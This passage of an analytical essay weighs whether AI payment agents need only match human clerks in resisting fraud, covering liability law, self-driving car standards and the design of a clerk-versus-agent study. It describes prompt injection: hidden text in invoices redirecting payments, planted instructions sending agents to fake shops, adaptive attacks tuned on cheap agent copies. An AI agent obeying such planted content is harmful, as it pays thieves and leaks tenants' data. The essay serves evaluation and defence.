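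For the association, Hill's point mainly affects how far to trust the £40,000 estimate. The board can predict a good deal about Daniel's next year from his ten years of work, but the agent's test results come from a version that its developer may replace next month. The board could reasonably ask for a margin, such as an estimated loss of £30,000, before it switched. This would not be prejudice against machines, since the board might want the same margin from a new clerk without references. Hill's argument fits prompt injection less well in one respect. He finds it reassuring that people are alike, but a thief can use one message against every copy of a model because the copies are alike.

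### Who loses the money, and who answers for it

The same total loss can also fall on different people. Suppose Daniel's mistakes cost the association £40,000 and the tenants nothing, while the agent's cost the association £25,000 and the tenants £15,000, because it sometimes leaks their bank details (the split is invented). The tenants are worse off with the agent. Nobody asked them about the change, but they didn't choose Daniel either, so their lack of consent isn't enough to rule out the agent. Their stronger complaint is that the association saves a salary while they face a new risk. Even if their losses stayed the same, they could ask why the association spent none of that saving on protecting them.

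After a theft, Daniel's manager can ask him what went wrong and discipline him if he ignored the rules. An agent will also produce an explanation on request, but it is more generated text and may not describe what caused the payment. Zerilli and colleagues' evidence weakens this contrast, since Daniel may not know why he trusted the email. An investigator with a full log can also run the same email through the agent a hundred times, delete one sentence, and see whether the payments stop, which would be impossible with Daniel.

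So the agent may be easier to investigate than Daniel. But nobody can discipline it, so someone else has to take responsibility for the theft. That could be the association, the developer, the bank or, if the agent was acting for a private user, that user.

### Does the scam comparison blame the user?

The Decoder objected that the comparison between prompt injection and scams in OpenAI's December 2025 post shifts responsibility onto users, "or at least suggests it's acceptable that agents fall for ..." because people fall for them too and still use the internet.

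The first half of that charge fits badly with what OpenAI was doing, which did not leave the repair to users. OpenAI announced the retrained Atlas agent in the same post, and it also planned to copy attacks it saw criminals using and build defences against them.

OpenAI asks users to help contain the attacks that get through. Its December post advises them to keep the agent logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Following that last piece of advice makes the agent much less useful, because many people would want one for exactly that kind of request. Banks also ask customers to take precautions, but those customers usually know when they themselves are making a payment.

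OpenAI's stated goal is higher than matching human reliability, and it never wrote that being fooled as often as a person would be acceptable. In a March 2026 post, it predicted that the most intelligent models would outdo people. But it was slow to give users a way to judge its progress. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the December update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI has since published success rates for newer models. Neither the December post nor the March one mentions compensation for a user whose agent gets fooled.

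The Decoder also concluded that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until somebody fixes the flaw. It noted that targeted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than three times out of ten, which it called unacceptable for agents that handle transactions. That figure presumably counts repeated attempts, since single attempts on the same model rarely succeeded in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. A rate that high would be a good reason to keep an agent away from a bank account. But refusing to use any agent until the flaw is fixed is open to the double-standard argument, because people still do their banking even though nobody has fixed the human weakness for scams.

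### The careful and competent driver

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for using human performance as a pass mark, and the UK has put such a standard into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put draft principles out for consultation in June that set the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver.

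This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The equivalent standard for the agent would be a clerk who always follows the procedure, rather than an average that includes clerks who skip the phone call to the supplier. Under the draft, vehicles should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, such as cyclists. A similar condition for AI agents would protect the tenants in the example above, so an agent could match human clerks' total losses and still fail this human-based standard.

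Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the government to go further. The department declined because nobody had defined a higher standard it could measure, and because a delay would postpone the safety benefits. It cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Officials will instead judge behaviour, such as whether a car anticipates hazards.

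Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, not just equally safe. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, and half judged human-driven cars while the rest judged self-driving ones. People tolerated self-driving cars as readily as human-driven ones only if the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of today's risk. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the research team called these results from a single survey "not conclusive".

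*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. On average, participants in the third wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but accepted a human driver who was safer than 68%. The researchers told half of these participants that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered participants' opinion of their own driving and the level of safety they wanted from human drivers, but had no detectable effect on the level they wanted from self-driving cars.

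Shariff and colleagues attribute these demands largely to a harmful bias. They cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The demands may be partly reasonable, since a driver who really is much safer than average would be at greater risk in a car only slightly safer than average, though most drivers can't be in that position.

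The surveys show what people say they want from an imaginary car, so they can't establish what the association should require of an agent. They do suggest that an agent "no worse than Daniel" may not reassure the tenants. Shariff and colleagues also describe earlier research on betrayal, in which people reacted especially badly when something meant to protect them caused the harm. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Tenants might likewise resent an agent more than a clerk for giving away their files.

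### Ice doesn't study the car

The comparison with cars doesn't account for attackers. Road hazards such as ice don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in a car's software or sensors, so a crash rate measured over millions of miles is a fair guide to the next million miles on similar roads. But a fraud rate is a good guide only while thieves keep behaving as they did when it was measured.

If a self-driving car matches human reliability this year and nobody changes it, it will probably still do so next year. An email agent may not, because thieves will have had a year to practise on it. Thieves adapt to people too, but swindlers have studied human weaknesses for centuries, so Daniel's loss rate already reflects a great deal of that effort, while the agent's may reflect very little. The agent therefore has to keep improving to keep up with Daniel.

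The Department for Transport also treats accidents and attacks separately. It considered adding resistance to cyberattacks to its safety principles but decided that other rules should deal with it. The consultation's proposals therefore use the careful and competent driver as a standard for driving, not for a car's security against hackers. By analogy, a human pass mark is better suited to judging an agent's honest mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, than its resistance to thieves.

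According to the law firm Ashfords, the Act also includes liability rules to assure drivers that they will not be held responsible while the car drives itself. Shoosmiths, another law firm, adds that companies must disclose safety data and face criminal penalties if they don't. Someone who lets an AI agent spend money has much less protection.

### Who pays today

Suppose Marta lives in the US and a thief steals her debit card number and uses it. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits her loss to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days. If the thief instead talks her into sending the money herself, she will often have to bear the loss. Backbase, which sells software to banks, writes that Regulation E has historically exempted banks from liability for transactions that the customer authorised. By contrast, UK banks have had to refund many consumers tricked into making a bank transfer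 since October 2024. The UK scheme covers only the smallest organisations, though, so it would probably not help a housing association.

Suppose that a planted instruction makes Marta's agent pay the thief. To her, it looks like theft because she never agreed to the payment. But Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The rule originated with human helpers. Someone who lends a relative a debit card is liable for the relative's overspending until they tell the bank to stop accepting the relative's payments.

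Goodwin's summary overstates how certain it is that an AI agent counts as such a helper. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), written for online shops, found that the US consumer finance regulator had issued no guidance on this as of November. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, while the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) worries that banks may end up paying. A hijacked agent is an especially awkward case because it is carrying out a thief's choice, whereas the relative who overspends is making their own.

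Marta has a better chance with a credit card. The test of authority is broad and arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But Goodwin notes that she can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the thief's shop never sends the kettle, she has a claim no matter who placed the order.

Visa and American Express have taken different approaches to liability for agents' actions. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company whose agents make payments. The rules create no new procedure for disputes, so the existing ones still apply. In April, American Express announced purchase protection for mistakes by registered agents, as Fortune reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says the protection will come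 in the future and will require the agent to have sent the company proof of what the customer wanted. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* gives examples of possible errors, such as buying the wrong size or from the wrong merchant. These are blunders rather than thefts, so the protection would cover a victim of prompt injection only if American Express defines "error" broadly.

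The fingerprint or face scan that ChatGPT Wallet requires should stop many thefts. But if a planted instruction sends the agent to a fake shop and Marta approves the purchase without noticing, the scan is evidence that she authorised it, which makes it harder for her to get her money back. The Decoder's objection is therefore stronger on liability than on repair, because OpenAI works to make the agent harder to fool, but Visa's rule makes the cardholder responsible for what the agent does.

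Governments may change this. According to Chargeflow, the UK Treasury asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents, and had not published its response by mid-November. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a law that would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none. Consumers would keep their rights whichever they chose. In the US, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

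Until such rules are settled, users can end up worse off even if agents lose no more money to thieves than people do. Suppose thieves take an average of £100 a year from Marta when she does her own shopping, and her bank refunds £60 of it. If her agent loses the same amount and the bank refunds nothing, her own loss rises from £40 to £100. The agent would have to lose no more than £40 a year to leave her no worse off. The developer pays nothing in either case, so it has less reason to reduce losses to that level than it would if it had to refund her.

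## What evidence would settle which comparison fits

Liability rules determine how much of a loss the user bears, but researchers can measure how large the loss is. Most of the figures so far for Daniel and the agent are invented. To replace them, researchers would have to study one job closely, since SusBench and DECEPTICON probably disagreed partly because they set different tasks. Here that job is Daniel's, which is to read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders, pay the genuine ones and keep bank details up to date.

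*GreyZone* (2026) contains a test that would fit into such a study. A banking assistant has an invoice on file from a supplier called Contoso. An attacker adds a note to the invoice to try to redirect the payment, and a user then makes an ordinary request for help paying the invoice. A fuller study would also give the same invoice to clerks.

### Four ways to run the inbox

The study needs four arms, or groups:

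- **Clerk alone:** one person handles the inbox and can pay invoices and change bank details without anyone's approval.
- **Clerk with controls:** a manager phones the supplier on a known number before any change of bank details, and approves all large payments.
- **Agent alone:** the agent has the clerk's powers and nobody checks its work.
- **Agent with controls:** the manager makes the same phone calls and approves the same payments.

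Comparing the clerk alone with the agent alone shows which is easier to fool. But the association is choosing between a clerk with controls and an agent with controls, so it mainly needs that comparison.

To keep the controls the same, the approver in the agent's arm should be a human manager, not a second copy of the same model. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity" by giving an AI access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments. The same managers should approve payments in both arms that have controls. They should know whether a clerk or an agent prepared each payment, because they would know in real life and might check one less carefully than the other.

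The clerk and the agent should have the same role, information and access. *GAIN* (2026), a test of how language models handle imperfect rules, gave people the same instructions as the models. Both could comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the case, and only the answer format differed. The invoice study should also let both clerks and agents escalate doubtful cases. It should give them the same payment limit and the same past correspondence, which the agents that Tan and colleagues tested didn't have.

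Incentives are harder to match. Daniel wants to keep his job, while the nearest thing an agent has to a motive is its standing instructions. These made a large difference in Litvak's tests, so the researchers should use instructions that a competent company would write, and publish them before the test begins.

### Clerks who don't know which emails are tests

Most published advice on human baselines concerns tests of what AI can do, but much of it applies here. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They want reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time and help they had, and what motivated them. They warn that people who get too little time, help or incentive may score badly, which makes a model look more dangerous by comparison.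 In a fraud study, the same mistake would make the agent look safer, because bored clerks are easier to fool.

Researchers often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says human baselines should be statistically robust and test conditions should resemble real use. It leaves tests of agents and simulated attacks to other guidance.

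The participants should be people who pay invoices for a living. Ersoy and colleagues put off a human baseline partly because it would have needed a sample that matched the census, but a study of invoice clerks would not need one. A mixed group of office workers might be harder to fool than clerks. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent fake phishing emails to 14,773 employees of one company over 15 months. The most vulnerable employees used computers every day for repetitive tasks in specialised software, as many invoice clerks do.

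The researchers also shouldn't remove careless participants, though many online studies do. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) tested 600 people from two recruitment websites and found that screening for attention skews the sample demographically. Screening would also remove some of the people a thief is most likely to fool.

People who know they are in a phishing study behave differently. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people role-played managing 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those people took longer and handled the phishing emails significantly better. They had become better at telling phishing from real email, not just more suspicious of everything. A baseline from clerks who know they are being tested on phishing would therefore hold the agent to a higher standard than Daniel meets in his ordinary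 work.

Workplace trials get around this by hiding the tests among real work. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received at most one fake email a month, at a random time, and never saw the same template twice. This made the tests less predictable and gave staff less chance to warn one another.

An invoice study could add dummy suppliers to the accounts months in advance and have them send ordinary invoices before any fraudulent ones. Payments to them would go to an account the researchers control. In the two arms without controls, the clerks and agents could pay these suppliers without approval, while the association kept its usual checks on real ones. Clerks would agree beforehand to occasional security tests without knowing the dates, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards. The agent should also work in a real inbox, since it might recognise an invented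 company with a dozen emails as a test.

### Attacks with the same budget

Each arm should face both attacks designed for people, such as a polite email about a new bank account, and attacks designed for agents, such as hidden text in an invoice. The researchers should report the two sets of results separately.

Each arm should also face adaptive attacks, which the attackers revise based on how the target behaves, as Tan and colleagues did with agents. For attacks on people, the attackers could get this feedback from practice clerks who are not in the study.

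The attackers need equal resources, but equal money and equal practice test different things. Suppose each team of attackers has £10,000, and a trial costs 10p on a private copy of the agent and £2 in wages on a practice clerk (all three figures are invented). The team attacking the agent can try 100,000 messages and the team attacking clerks only 5,000. This version reflects real life, where agents are cheaper to practise on. Giving both teams 5,000 trials instead would show which target is easier to fool after the same amount of practice. Researchers should run both versions, because an agent that does worse only in the equal-money version is no more gullible than a clerk but is still a bigger risk.

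The study should include several agents. Tan and colleagues took the emails adapted to each of six agents and tested them on all six. On their 0-to-1 failure score, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.04. The score depended more on which agent received the email than on which agent the attacker had practised on, so the association would learn little about the agent it plans to buy from a result for "AI agents" in general.

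Evaluators also have to check that the attacks are competent. In the invoice test in *GreyZone*, the assistant had to ask the user to confirm a payment before submitting it. The researchers had given their automated attack software information about this step. *GreyZone* uses the case to argue that evaluators should check whether such software accounts for a workflow's rules. An attack that ignores the confirmation step makes an agent look safer than it would be against a thief who plans for it.

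### What to measure

**Success per attempt** is the share of all fraudulent requests, including those nobody opened, that lead to a payment or a leak. A campaign is all the messages that use the same story, and **success per campaign** is the share of campaigns in which at least one attempt works.

The two can differ greatly. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. A median of 10% clicked the link in any one campaign, but over 56% clicked at least once. That is close to the 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) expected if everyone had a 10% chance of clicking each month. Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than paying a thief, so these rates can't be used to estimate Daniel's.

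**Loss per success** is the money still missing after the bank has recovered what it can, with leaked data counted separately. The study should also record overpayments to honest-looking suppliers. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) points out that a genuine supplier can deliver a real service and still overcharge, which an identity check won't reveal.

**Time to detection** should run from the arrival of the first fraudulent message until someone raises the alarm. A large workforce may do well on this measure. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and the speed of the reports suggested that a company could detect a new campaign within minutes. But the alarm may have to come from people who weren't fooled. A smaller study, *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023), found that participants who fell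 for the email told no one. Agents should have a reporting button too.

Phishing trials spread out their emails to stop staff from warning one another. This helps measure individual mistakes, but it leaves out the warnings, which are part of how people protect a company. The study should therefore send some campaigns slowly, to measure success per attempt, and others to every inbox at once, to measure detection.

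**Correlation between failures** is how much more likely a message is to fool a second target once it has fooled one. Suppose half of the emails each fool 2% of clerks and the other half each fool 18%. The average success rate is 10%, but an email that has fooled one clerk has a 16.4% chance of fooling the next, because it probably came from the more convincing half. If the average for agents is also 10%, but an email that has fooled one copy of an agent has a 60% chance of fooling the next, then copies share weaknesses far more than clerks do.

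Measuring **useful work completed** keeps an agent from passing by refusing to do anything. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a suitable task, in which an agent compares six invoices line by line with purchase orders and delivery records, and posts only those that match. In one version, a delivery record changes partway through to show rejected goods, so an invoice that seemed correct no longer matches. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian pair attacks with harmless emails that an agent should act on. In one harmless email, a finance coordinator writes that an expense form is due that day and suggests that the assistant send it, which the user had asked it to do.

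Researchers should also count the managers' time. Srivastava and Paul report a median agent payment of $0.007. A human review costs about a dollar, or 143 times as much. A housing association can afford that on a £600 invoice, but a business whose agents make thousands of tiny payments can't afford to review each one.

### Why rare failures need large samples

Suppose the agent with controls faces 30 fraudulent requests and pays none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, or about 10% for 30 attempts.

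| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% |

If the clerk with controls pays 1 fraudulent request in 100, an agent that resists all 30 attempts in a trial could still be nearly ten times worse. To show that it is no worse, the agent would have to resist about 300 attempts without a failure. With one failure in 300, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%. For a disaster such as leaking every tenant's file, the association might accept only one success in 100,000 attempts. No realistic trial can show that an agent meets that limit, so the association would have to remove one of the agent's powers instead.

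Comparing two arms takes more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 2%, each arm needs about 1,140 attempts. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, which may be closer to those in offices with controls, each arm needs about 4,700 attempts, or 470 clerks if each receives ten fake requests over a year.

Researchers can cheaply run an agent thousands of times, but repeating the same few emails doesn't solve the problem. Running 30 emails 100 times each gives 3,000 attempts, but if the email largely determines the outcome, the effective sample is closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10% than 0.1%. The choice of email also matters a lot with people. Ho and colleagues found that dull emails fooled 1% to 2% of employees, while others fooled as many as 30%. With only a handful of emails, chance could determine whether the clerk or the agent does better, so the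 study needs hundreds of different emails. It also needs an analysis that separates the effect of the email from that of the clerk or agent. The US standards agency NIST has shown how statistical models can do something similar for the questions in AI benchmarks.

Even with a large sample, the 3/n bound covers only attacks like those in the study.

### What each result would favour

McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance. The invoice study should do the same, so that nobody can choose a pass mark after seeing the results. For example, the association might decide beforehand that "no worse" means an expected loss at most £5,000 a year higher than with Daniel. The table applies only if the sample is large enough to detect the differences it describes.

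| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| With controls, the agent loses no more than the clerk, even to adaptive attacks, and does as much work | The director's pass mark, for this job and this agent |
| The agent and the clerk are fooled equally often, but a message that fools one copy fools most of the others | The critics' argument about copies; a pass mark per attempt is not enough |
| The agent alone loses much more than the clerk alone, but the two lose about the same with controls | Copying workplace safeguards |
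| With the same access and controls, the agent still loses more per success | The critics' argument that a fooled agent does more harm |
| The agent resists attacks designed for people but obeys hidden text | Separate standards for each kind of attack |
| The agent does as well as the clerk until attackers practise on it | Regular retesting; a single comparison with people soon goes out of date |
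| The agent is fooled less often but rejects many genuine invoices | Neither side, until the association adds the cost of late payments |
| No arm with controls fails, but each faced only 30 attacks | Nobody; the study was too small |

A mixed result seems most likely. The agent might do well until attackers adapted their emails to it, as several agents did in the tests by Tan and colleagues. The director would then be right that it beats Daniel against ordinary fraud, but so would a critic who said it loses to a determined thief. The association would still need to know how many of its attackers are determined, which a trial can't measure.

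Repeating the study with each new generation of models would also test OpenAI's prediction that the most intelligent models will resist social engineering better than people do.

### Incident reports that count exposure

Records from real companies could show how often thieves attack and how much they take. Many companies could already contribute such records. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September survey of 501 US IT and security managers, commissioned by the email security company IRONSCALES. Among the companies that use agents, 30% let them reach finance, billing, purchasing or payment systems.

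In the survey, 77% of respondents said an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year. This includes suspected cases, and 57% reported a confirmed one. Eyal Benishti, the company's chief executive, told Hinton that an agent that had only summarised a phishing email would count, even if nobody acted on the summary. He also said the company had no data on financial losses.

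Times 3 Technologies' *Beyond the red flags* (2026) cites a survey of payment fraud in general that happened to produce almost the same number. The Association for Financial Professionals found that 76% of the US organisations it surveyed had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. Neither figure is a failure rate, because a company that stopped one fake invoice counts the same as one that paid fifty.

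A useful incident report would also include how many invoices clerks and agents each handled and, as far as anyone can tell, how many were fraudulent. In an invented example, 12 thefts occur through clerks, who handle 1.2 million invoices, and 3 through agents, who handle 100,000. Agents account for a quarter as many thefts as clerks but have three times the theft rate, at 30 per million invoices compared with 10. The report should also record whether an AI summary had influenced the person who paid.

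### Insurance claims

Insurers have a financial reason to investigate losses, and fraud already causes a large share of the losses at some of them. Hinton reports that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 85% of losses at one insurer, Resilience, in the first half of 2026.

Insurers' records may not separate agents from people, however. Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) adds that insurers are still working out who is liable for losses caused by AI systems.

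This uncertainty could bias the data in the agents' favour. Hinton quotes lawyers who say that social engineering cover commonly applies to "an employee’s good-faith reliance on fraudulent communications". If insurers pay when a thief deceives Daniel but refuse when the thief deceives an agent, their totals for paid claims will make agents look safer than they are. Researchers would need every claim companies filed, including rejected ones, and a record of whether a person or an agent approved each fraudulent payment.

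### Losses before and after the switch

The most direct field evidence would come from companies that replace clerks with agents, but one company's accounts would be weak evidence. Suppose Daniel paid four thieves a year on average, and the agent paid two in its first year. Even if the underlying average were still four, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer thefts in a year.

With hundreds of companies, luck matters less, but losses might fall for other reasons, such as better spam filters or a police operation against one gang. Ho and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research on phishing training. Employees in that research clicked less over time, but without an untrained group for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether the emails had become less convincing.

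Researchers would therefore have to compare companies that switch with similar ones that keep their clerks. Suppose average losses fall from £40,000 to £30,000 a year where agents take over, and from £40,000 to £25,000 where clerks stay (again, invented figures). The comparison suggests that the agents added £5,000 a year to losses, even though losses fell by £10,000 after the switch. Careful companies may adopt agents earlier or later than careless ones, which would distort the result. A group of housing associations that all planned to switch could avoid this by drawing lots to decide who goes first.
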